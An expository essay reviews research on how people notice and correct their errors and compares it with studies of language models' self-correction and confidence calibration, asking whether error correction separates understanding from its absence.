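Understanding a subject helps people somewhat with altered problems, but many who understand it still fail them. A critic of language models can accept this but argue that people notice and correct their errors while machines do not.

Recovering from errors draws on four abilities: noticing that something is wrong, locating the mistake, repairing it, and knowing beforehand that one is likely to fail. The young Recife vendor who wrote 200 for 35 × 4 would have needed the first three to find the misplaced carry and correct the sum unaided. With the fourth, he might have avoided the written method and worked out the price in his head.

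*Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) reviews research that separates detecting an error, identifying it and recovering from it, because a person can notice an error without knowing what it is, or know what it is without being able to undo it.

### Slips and mistakes

One afternoon in the early 1970s, the psychologist James Reason was making tea when his cat howled to be fed, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's last book on error, retells the story. Reason went on to distinguish slips, which are errors in carrying out a correct plan, from mistakes, in which a person correctly carries out a wrong plan. Lapses are failures of memory, such as forgetting to make the tea.

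Reason gives medical examples of slips and mistakes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the ordinary dose of a drug, not realizing that kidney disease calls for an adjustment, has made a mistake.

People notice slips more easily than mistakes because a slip conflicts with what they meant to do. Reason only had to look into the teapot. The junior doctor did what he intended, so he can learn of his mistake only from its results, if he connects them with the dose, or from someone who knows better. People tend to hold on to a diagnosis once they have settled on it. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1984 study by David Woods in which operators easily detected their own errors of execution, but it took an outsider with a fresh mind to detect errors of diagnosis.

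SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an article on an aviation safety site, gives average rates for three of Reason's categories. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Kind of error | People notice | People notice and correct | Corrected, out of those noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses in routine actions | 86% | about 70% | 81% |
| Mistakes in applying a familiar rule | 73% | about 50% | 68% |
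| Mistakes in reasoning where no familiar rule fits | 70% | about 25% | 36% |

SKYbrary does not cite the studies behind these averages, and the ranges around them are wide (50% to 90% for noticing rule-based mistakes), so the order of the rows deserves more weight than the numbers. That order raises a problem for the claim about recovery. People recover best from slips, which are weak evidence of poor understanding, and worst from bad plans on unfamiliar problems, which are the failures that critics of language models usually cite.

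### Errors in the middle of a problem

In an early laboratory study, *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) had people think aloud while solving two statistics problems. The participants made 56 errors and detected 25 of them (45%). About half of the detected errors were computational. The researchers also told participants to check each step in various ways after finishing it, which removed nine errors. At least 22 of the 56 errors therefore remained after these checks.

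People most often caught an error because a calculation gave an extreme value. This cue helps with a probability of 1.4 but not with a wrong probability of 0.4, which looks ordinary. Carl Martin Allwood extended the work in 1984, and Blavier and colleagues summarize the kinds of episode in which people found errors. Sometimes people saw an odd result and immediately guessed the cause. Sometimes they felt uneasy but could not say why. They also found errors during routine checks, when they did not suspect a problem.

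Suppose a system without understanding leaves 90% of its errors unnoticed, and one with understanding leaves 55% unnoticed, as the study's participants did. If the two kinds of system are equally likely beforehand, an unnoticed error raises the probability that the system lacks understanding from 50% to 62% (odds of 90 to 55). The 55% may be too high for people who understand statistics, because some of the participants may not have understood it.

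People notice more of their errors in simple timed tasks. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness with the novel speeded inference task* (2026), people made errors on 18.3% of trials and noticed 69.1% of those errors. The average participant left 27 errors unnoticed, but one left seven and another 95.

People correct some errors without noticing them. When they have to respond quickly with the left or right hand, the muscles of the wrong arm sometimes contract slightly before the correct hand responds. Blavier and colleagues report that participants in several studies made ten times as many of these partial errors as full ones, and corrected all of them in time. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, review similar evidence that people can detect, stop and correct errors before they fully develop. But in *Detecting and correcting partial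 errors* (2013), when participants were asked after each trial whether they had made a partial error, they were mostly sure that they had not, even when they had. These corrections are quick and reliable, but they concern finger movements and don't help people correct mistakes such as choosing the wrong statistical test.

### Checking finished work

Human reliability research measures how often people err at work and how many errors later checks catch. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) puts the error rate for simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a line of a program, at 1% to 5%. AT&T inspected 2.5 million lines of code and found errors in 3.7% of them (Graden and Horsley, 1986). Across 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone made errors in 3.9% of spreadsheet cells.

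People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In the studies Panko collected, people caught 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. Inspectors working alone find only 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of software, according to a series of studies that began with Glenford Myers's in 1978.

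Small error rates add up across linked cells. If each of 25 cells has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.961²⁵, or about 63%. Finding and fixing 60% of the errors lowers the rate per cell to 1.56%, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance of at least one error.

Experience helps people find errors less than one might expect. Panko cites a 1993 study by Dennis Galletta and colleagues in which experienced spreadsheet users inspected spreadsheets faster than others but found no more errors. *Reducing number entry errors* (2010) argues that skilled users pay less attention to routine results, so they are more likely to miss their own slips when typing numbers.

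*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (2015) separates finding an error from repairing it. Readers missed 39% of the errors in unmarked passages, but they left only 7% uncorrected when the researchers marked the errors for them. In SKYbrary's figures for unfamiliar problems, by contrast, people noticed most of their mistakes but corrected few. Readers can easily fix a misspelt word once someone points to it because they already know the spelling, whereas people who notice that a plan has failed still have to find a better one.

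Those readers were checking passages by someone else, and people's own writing seems harder to check. Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton reported in 1993 that students missed more errors in essays they had recently written than in essays by other students. Writers know what they meant to say and may read that instead of what is on the page.

Having a second person check the work reduces errors modestly. In a 1992 trial in an Australian hospital, Kruse and colleagues compared medicines given by one nurse with medicines given by two who checked each other. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. A lone software inspector finds about the same share of errors. Two people who read the same chart in the same ward can easily make the same error, and the second may trust the first.

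### Doubts about a tempting answer

People may sense an error without correcting it. In 2013 Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé gave 248 French students the bat-and-ball problem and a version without a tempting wrong answer, in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. About 21% solved the first and 98% the second. Students who gave the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem rated their confidence at about 83%, compared with about 93% on the other version. The researchers concluded that people who make this mistake have some awareness of their error.

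Other psychologists argue that people may be less confident because the bat-and-ball problem is harder to read and work out, not because they sense that "ten cents" is wrong. In 2016 Eoin Travers, Jonathan Rolison and Aidan Feeney tracked people's mouse movements as they chose among answers to similar problems. People who chose the right answer often moved towards the tempting one first, but those who chose the tempting one showed no sign of being drawn to the right one. An average drop in confidence could also combine people who have real doubts with people who have none.

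Even on De Neys's interpretation, these people had only a slight ability to notice their errors. They were still 83% confident in the wrong answers they gave. In 59 studies of the problem with more than 72,000 participants, published in 2023, Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick found that many people stood by their first answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Studdiford and Lupyan likewise found that people repeated and justified their wrong answers about everyday cause and effect.

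### Knowing when one is likely to fail

People who can tell when they are likely to fail can slow down, check or ask for help. Psychologists study this ability by measuring calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 70% of the questions they feel 70% sure about.

In a classic 1977 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people judged whether children's drawings were by European or Asian children and estimated the chance that they were right. They were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but their average confidence was 68%. On easier questions the gap closed, and people who got more than about 80% right tended to be slightly underconfident. In a related study with Paul Slovic the same year, people gave odds that their answers to general knowledge questions were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which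 imply a 99% chance of being right, they were right about 73% of the time.

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting objected in 1991 that experimenters choose tricky questions. A person who uses a sensible cue, such as guessing that the city with the better-known football team is larger, will do badly on a set with too many exceptions. The researchers gave people selected general knowledge questions and comparisons between pairs of German cities drawn at random. On the selected questions, people were 67% confident and 53% right. On the random pairs, they were 71% confident and 72% right.

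People are well calibrated on questions like those they usually meet, and overconfident on questions chosen to mislead them. The altered problems that researchers set for language models resemble the misleading questions. If people's advantage over models is knowing when a problem is beyond them, the evidence for that advantage is weakest on these altered problems, where critics cite it.

Panko suggests that people stay overconfident about their own work because they remember the errors they fix but don't know how many remain. For example, someone who finds six of the ten errors in a spreadsheet remembers finding six but doesn't know that four are left.

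In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that the least skilled people are the worst judges of their own skill. They tested Cornell students on humour, logic and grammar. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that producing a right answer and recognizing one take the same knowledge, so people who lack it make errors and also fail to see them.

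Much of this gap could arise even if unskilled people were no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. If nobody knew how they compared with others and everyone guessed the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, which averages about the 12th percentile, would overrate itself by about 48 points, and the top quarter would underrate itself by about 28. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a similar criticism in 2002. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the self-rated and measured intelligence of 929 people, using methods that avoid this artefact, and found no evidence of the effect. In 2021, however, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the original design with much larger samples and concluded that low scorers were somewhat worse at telling whether their answers were right.

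Low scorers in Kruger and Dunning's studies rated themselves below high scorers, so the data never supported the popular claim that incompetent people think they are better than experts. The statistical criticism also leaves one of their experiments largely intact. They gave students ten problems based on Wason's card task, and those in the bottom quarter solved almost none but thought they had solved about half. Some students then had a short lesson in the logic, and low scorers who had it cut their estimates sharply when they looked at their answers again. This is direct evidence that understanding helps people notice errors. It also means that people whose errors come from a gap in understanding are the least able to see them, which fits Reason's point about mistakes.

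### People working alone and people with help

These findings describe errors that people catch largely on their own. Outside the laboratory, people also have paper, instruments, checklists, colleagues and time, and much of their reputation for recovering from errors may come from this help.

The evidence is mixed on how much people need outside help to notice and correct their errors. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Abigail Sellen's diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, found that people discovered errors from the action itself, from its outcome, or because something in the world stopped them, as when a key will not turn. In *Error handling in office work with computers*, observers recorded 1,155 errors by 198 German clerical workers, who spent about a tenth of their computer time dealing with errors. The tasks were largely routine, and just over 11% of the errors required a colleague,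 a manual, an advisory service or on-screen help.

Pilots often rely on other people to notice their errors. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) analysed aviation incidents and found that lapses and mistakes mostly came to light through air traffic control. Incident records probably exaggerate this, because an error that a pilot catches within seconds rarely becomes an incident. Interviews by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found that monitoring the flight, cross-checking other crew members, knowing them well and expecting errors all helped pilots detect errors.

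Working with others can help people avoid errors on the card task. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave it to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right two cards, compared with 75% of the groups. This is more than we would expect if groups succeeded only when they included someone who could solve the task alone. If each member had a 9% chance of doing so, a group of six would include at least one solver only 43% of the time. The 9% is a rough figure because it comes from three people, but the larger experiment that Ragni and colleagues reported put the rate even lower, at under 6%. Discussion therefore seems to have led some groups to an answer that none of their members would have reached alone.

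Groups catch more errors when their members overlook different ones. If three software inspectors each independently find 30% of the errors in a program, together they will find about 66%. If all three overlook the same kind of error, the second and third add little. Companies that inspect code in teams of three to five, as Panko describes, benefit as much from the differences between inspectors as from the extra hours.

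The claim that people recover from their errors could mean that they do so alone or with help. When the question is whether people understand what they are doing, the right comparison is a person working alone. If an air traffic controller notices that a pilot is at the wrong altitude, this shows that the controller understands the situation, not that the pilot does. When the question is reliability, such as whether to trust a payroll to a clerk or a program, the comparison should include the clerk's manual and supervisor, as well as any checks the program would have.

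Using help well is partly an individual skill. A doctor who looks up an unfamiliar drug has recognized, before making an error, that she is likely to make one. This depends on her calibration, or how well her confidence matches her accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were most overconfident on the hardest questions, where they would gain most from asking for help.

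## Whether error correction separates people from machines

People working alone leave many of their own errors uncorrected, so a critic who claims that error correction separates people from machines has to show that models are clearly worse at correcting theirs. The evidence for that was much stronger in 2023 than it is now.

### Models that review their own answers

Self-correction means noticing an error in one's own answer and replacing it with a right answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had language models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The models received no outside information about whether the first answer was right. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point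 on arithmetic, but one review cut its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from 75.8% to 38.1%.

Earlier studies had reported gains because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on arithmetic rose to 97.5%, but the model did not have to notice its own errors.

Reviewing can lower accuracy even if a model notices some of its errors. Suppose that a model starts with accuracy a, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

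a′ = a + (1 − a)r − ad.

Review raises accuracy only if r/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where r is the share of wrong answers it repairs, d is the share of right answers it spoils, and a is the starting accuracy. For GPT-4, which starts at 95.5%, that threshold is about 21. A review that repaired half of its wrong answers would still lower its accuracy if it spoiled more than 2.4% of the right ones. For a person who starts at 60%, the threshold is only 1.5. Studies of people checking their work usually count the errors people find but not the right answers they spoil, so the human figures may look better than they would on Huang and colleagues' measure.

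Some reported gains from self-correction did not come from models noticing their errors. On a constrained writing task, an earlier study raised a model's score from 44.0% to 67.0% by having it revise its work. Huang and colleagues noticed that the instructions for revising described the task better than the original instructions. When they put the fuller description at the start, the model scored 81.8% without revising and 75.1% after revising. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes a similar problem with marking. If a program cannot find the answer in a model's first reply, it marks the reply wrong, so a second reply that gives the same answer in a format the program can read looks like a correction.

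*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024) surveyed research on self-correction and found no study in which models succeeded at general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback. Self-correction worked when models received reliable outside feedback, when they had been further trained for it on a large scale, and on a few unusually suitable tasks. The usual obstacle was detecting the error.

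A low rate of self-correction does not always indicate a weaker model, though. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures detecting, locating and correcting errors separately, and reports that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one from DeepSeek. It proposes that strong models make "deeper" errors, which is plausible because a model that already gets the easy questions right has only hard ones left to correct. The same effect would distort a comparison of self-correction rates between people and a model that outperforms them at the task.

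### The same error as the user's or the model's own

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the simplest items, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the answer given is 3. Other items had errors in the middle of multi-step solutions, including 448 solutions in which a language model had made a genuine mistake.

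Tsui defined a model's blind spot as one minus the ratio of its success rate when the error is in its own reply to its success rate when the error is the user's. A model that reaches the right answer in 18 of 100 cases with its own errors and 50 of 100 with the user's has a blind spot of 1 − 18/50, or 64%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

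Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer in 56.7% of cases without it and 90.2% with it, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it (90.8%). The word hints that something is wrong but does not locate or explain the error, so the models must have had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. These tests all started from wrong answers, so they do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one, as GPT-3.5 did when it reviewed its answers.

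Tests that use planted errors also overstate how much models could correct if they checked their answers. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. After learning to predict text, chatbots learn from examples of good replies, and the people who write or choose those replies prefer polished ones. In the datasets of such examples that he examined, the typical reply contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". Replies in two large datasets generated by reasoning models typically contained 30 to 170 of them. When he trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included errors and corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, but the model became better at correcting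 mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a habit of checking.

Even after improving, the trained model reached the right answer on only 23% of the genuine mistakes when the error was its own and 30% when it was the user's. Its blind spot was small partly because it did badly in both conditions.

Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when errors were presented as their own and when they were presented as the user's. When he subtracted the average difference while the models processed an error of their own, they corrected more errors, as if the text had come from the user. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) similarly concludes that relabelling roles affects whether models explicitly flag errors.

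The blind spot resembles students' trouble with proofreading their own essays. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes failures that people usually avoid from those that copy human biases, and a tendency to overlook one's own errors seems closer to a copied bias. But the resemblance is only in behaviour, because the students wrote the errors they missed, whereas the errors Tsui's models missed had been planted.

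### Errors planted in the middle of a solution

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, asked 13 models to finish partial solutions to school arithmetic problems. They tested each model on 100 problems, once with a correct beginning and once with a false calculation in it. In one problem, the partial solution adds 42 buttons and 14 buttons to get 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini continued from 54 and got the wrong answer.

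| Model | Correct beginning | False calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

Large models recovered from nearly all of these errors. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called one false calculation a typo and redid it. The models did worse when the units changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to 91% after an unannounced switch from minutes to seconds in the solution. However, some questions did not specify the units of the answer, so the marks for those questions are doubtful.

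The test is more like checking a colleague's work than checking one's own, because the models treated the beginning of each solution as something supplied to them. The spreadsheet experiments showed that people are also unreliable at checking others' work. But spreadsheets are longer than these solutions, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested no people, so the results don't show whether people or models are better at it.

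Models can also recover from an error without any sign that they noticed it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports on errors planted in the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models. On school arithmetic, the models gave the right final answer but left the error in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered in 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of harder ones.

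People also correct some errors without awareness, as when the wrong hand starts to move and stops. If recovery is what matters, a model's hidden correction counts in its favour. But a right answer despite faulty reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model can notice its errors, as understanding is claimed to let people do. It also makes the answer harder to check by reading the reasoning.

### Reasoning training and running code

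Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. One with 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained from a Llama model, corrected 65.6% of the genuine mistakes when they were its own and 62.5% when they were the user's. Before this training, the Llama model's blind spot on the same items was 31.7%. Although the retrained model still left about a third of the mistakes uncorrected, the finding weakens any claim that machines inherently cannot correct themselves, because much the same network can gain the ability through further training.

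Newer methods train models directly to correct their mistakes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) proposes teaching models to write a step that marks the previous one as wrong, and then a corrected version. The training starts with ordinary reasoning steps, because a model that judges steps badly will also revise them badly. Kruger and Dunning made a similar point about people.

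Running code gives a model the outside feedback that Kamoi and colleagues found so useful, since a crash or failed test can reveal a mistake without anyone knowing the right answer beforehand. But a program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. People also have trouble noticing wrong results that look ordinary.

Code removes some errors, but the model also has to identify where it is likely to go wrong. On one type of letter-string problem, GPT-4 had code available but rarely used it to measure the step, and it usually failed.

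### Confidence before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and chatbots judge their own performance on the same tasks. In three of its five studies, participants did a short practice round with feedback, predicted their score on the main task, did that task without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right. The tasks were naming 20 rough sketches, answering 22 obscure trivia questions and answering 30 questions about an unnamed university. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study, and each chatbot did each task 30 or 100 times.

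The last column of the table gives the average distance between an individual's estimate and actual score, before and after the task.

| Task | Who | Score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95 → 2.36 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47 → 3.67 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.10 → 13.47 |
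| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.51 → 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.39 → 3.42 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.94 → 6.65 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.15 → 1.44 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.50 → 2.07 |
| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
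| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a public account of the study, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their estimates. Gemini scored worst and adjusted worst. It recognized fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. ChatGPT also became more confident after the sketches, although it had done no better than it predicted.

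The full results do not support that. Haiku's estimates improved in both of its studies and Sonnet's in one of two. People's estimates improved clearly with the sketches, only marginally on the university questions (which could be chance), and not at all on the trivia.

People lowered their estimates after every task, which makes overconfident people more accurate but can make others less accurate. After the trivia, their average estimate was below 11, the score that pure guessing would produce. A general loss of confidence could explain the whole improvement on the university questions, but not on the sketches, where the average estimate fell by 0.23 and the average error fell by 0.59. If everyone had lowered their estimate by 0.23, the average error could not have fallen by more than that. People must have changed their estimates by different amounts, mostly towards their own scores, though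 part of this may be extreme estimates moving back towards the average.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people use cues from experience, such as how easily a name comes to mind. Sketches give a strong cue, because people usually know whether they recognize an owl, but obscure trivia gives almost none. The item-by-item ratings fit this explanation. The measure was the probability that a right answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 means no insight. People scored 0.79 on the sketches and 0.50 on the trivia. ChatGPT scored 0.76 and Gemini 0.74 on the sketches, and Sonnet scored 0.65 on the trivia.

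Across all five studies, chatbots estimated their overall scores more accurately than people did in 13 of 24 comparisons and less accurately in seven. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, since 100 runs of one chatbot differ much less than 100 people do. The models date from early 2025 or before.

Other studies suggest that models contain information about their own reliability that their stated confidence does not reflect. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which users do not normally see, were high more often when the answer was right. On a Chinese nursing examination, *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*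 found that four systems gave 88% to 94% of their wrong answers with high confidence.

How models compare with experts depends on which kind of confidence researchers use. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, both models and experts were more accurate when they were more confident, but researchers calculated the models' confidence from internal probabilities and asked the experts to state theirs. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that the true test is to ask a model how sure it is. Researchers can ask a chatbot this directly, whereas they have to infer a rat's confidence from how long it waits for food.

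*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models were less overconfident, and adjusted their confidence to question difficulty more as people do, when researchers asked for confidence separately from the answer. Huff and Ulakci (2024), in *Judgment of Learning*, compared how well people and ChatGPT models predict memory performance and concluded that generative AI still lacks this ability. People draw on experience of their own memory when they predict what they will remember, so their extra cues may matter most in this kind of task.

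### Whether noticing errors is part of understanding

A simple spell-checker underlines every word that is not on its list. It finds "recieve" faster than most people can, but it does not understand the word, so the ability to find errors is not enough for understanding. Like LOOK-UP, the program consults a list and fails on cases the list does not cover. It accepts "I left it over their" because every word is on the list, and it underlines a correctly spelled surname that is missing from it.

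If an engineer is too sure of herself to check her arithmetic and sends off drawings with a misplaced decimal point, she has been careless, but few people would say that she doesn't understand how loads work. Understanding therefore doesn't require noticing one's own errors.

A defender of the claim could reply that the engineer would see the mistake as soon as she looked at it. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim by separating recognizing an error (seeing that a step is wrong when one considers it) from checking (deciding to look). Recognition is closely tied to understanding. Someone who knows that three coconuts cost 105 cruzeiros and sees nothing wrong with a price of 200 for four doesn't grasp how price depends on quantity. If understanding consists of abilities, recognizing such errors is one of them. If it consists of an inner model, recognizing such an error is good evidence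 of having one, because a list of known mistakes would rarely include that error.

Checking one's work is a separate skill from knowing the subject. It depends on habit, time, the stakes, and how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. An engineer who rarely checks calculations might check all of them for a strict employer, without having learned anything more about bridges.

Tsui similarly divides self-correction into having the knowledge, applying it to one's own text, and starting to re-examine an answer. Like the engineer, the models without reasoning training could recognize planted errors but did not check for them. They usually could not correct their own errors even when these were presented as the user's, which is a more serious failing.

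Failing to recognize an error is therefore stronger evidence of a lack of understanding than failing to check for one. In the earlier calculation, one unnoticed error raised the probability that someone lacks understanding from 50% to only 62%. Suppose that when someone else points to the faulty step, people who understand still miss the error 10% of the time, and people who lack understanding miss it 70% of the time. A miss then raises the probability from 50% to about 88% (odds of 70 to 10).

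Recognizing errors also requires not marking correct answers as wrong. A system that called every answer wrong would catch every error, so scoring only the errors caught would rank it above any person who missed one.

### Alone or with the usual aids

The fair test of understanding compares a person working alone with a model working alone, which requires deciding what counts as the model's own work. A reasoning model's written reasoning counts, as a person's notes on scrap paper would. If a researcher adds "Wait" to that reasoning, the model is getting outside help, like a student whose teacher asks "Are you sure?" If training leads the model to write "Wait" unprompted, the check is its own. The person should also have time to review, because a ban on rereading would hide their ability to correct errors.

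A comparison of reliability should include each side's usual aids, such as code and tests for a model. Working with others may help people more than it helps models, as groups' success on Wason's card task suggests. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate arithmetic problems over two rounds, which took nine replies and scored 83.0%. That was better than a single answer (76.7%) but worse than a majority vote among nine separate answers (88.2%), perhaps because copies of one model gain little from each other's answers. Newer models, or mixtures of different ones, might do better.

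No published study seems to have compared how well people and models correct their own natural errors on the same problems. Such a study would need problems on which both start with about the same accuracy, so that neither is left with only the hardest errors to correct. For example, people and a model might each get 80 of 100 problems right and then review all 100 without knowing which are wrong. People might correct eight errors and change two right answers to wrong ones, ending at 86, while the model corrects three errors and changes five right answers to wrong ones, ending at 78.

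If people corrected more of their own errors than a model did on the same problems, the cause would still be open. Researchers could then show people and the model the errors each had left uncorrected, presented as someone else's work and mixed with correct solutions. If the model found as many as people did, the difference would lie in how they check their own work, and training or a prompt might fix that. If people found most of the errors and the model could not tell wrong solutions from right ones, that would be evidence of a difference in understanding.
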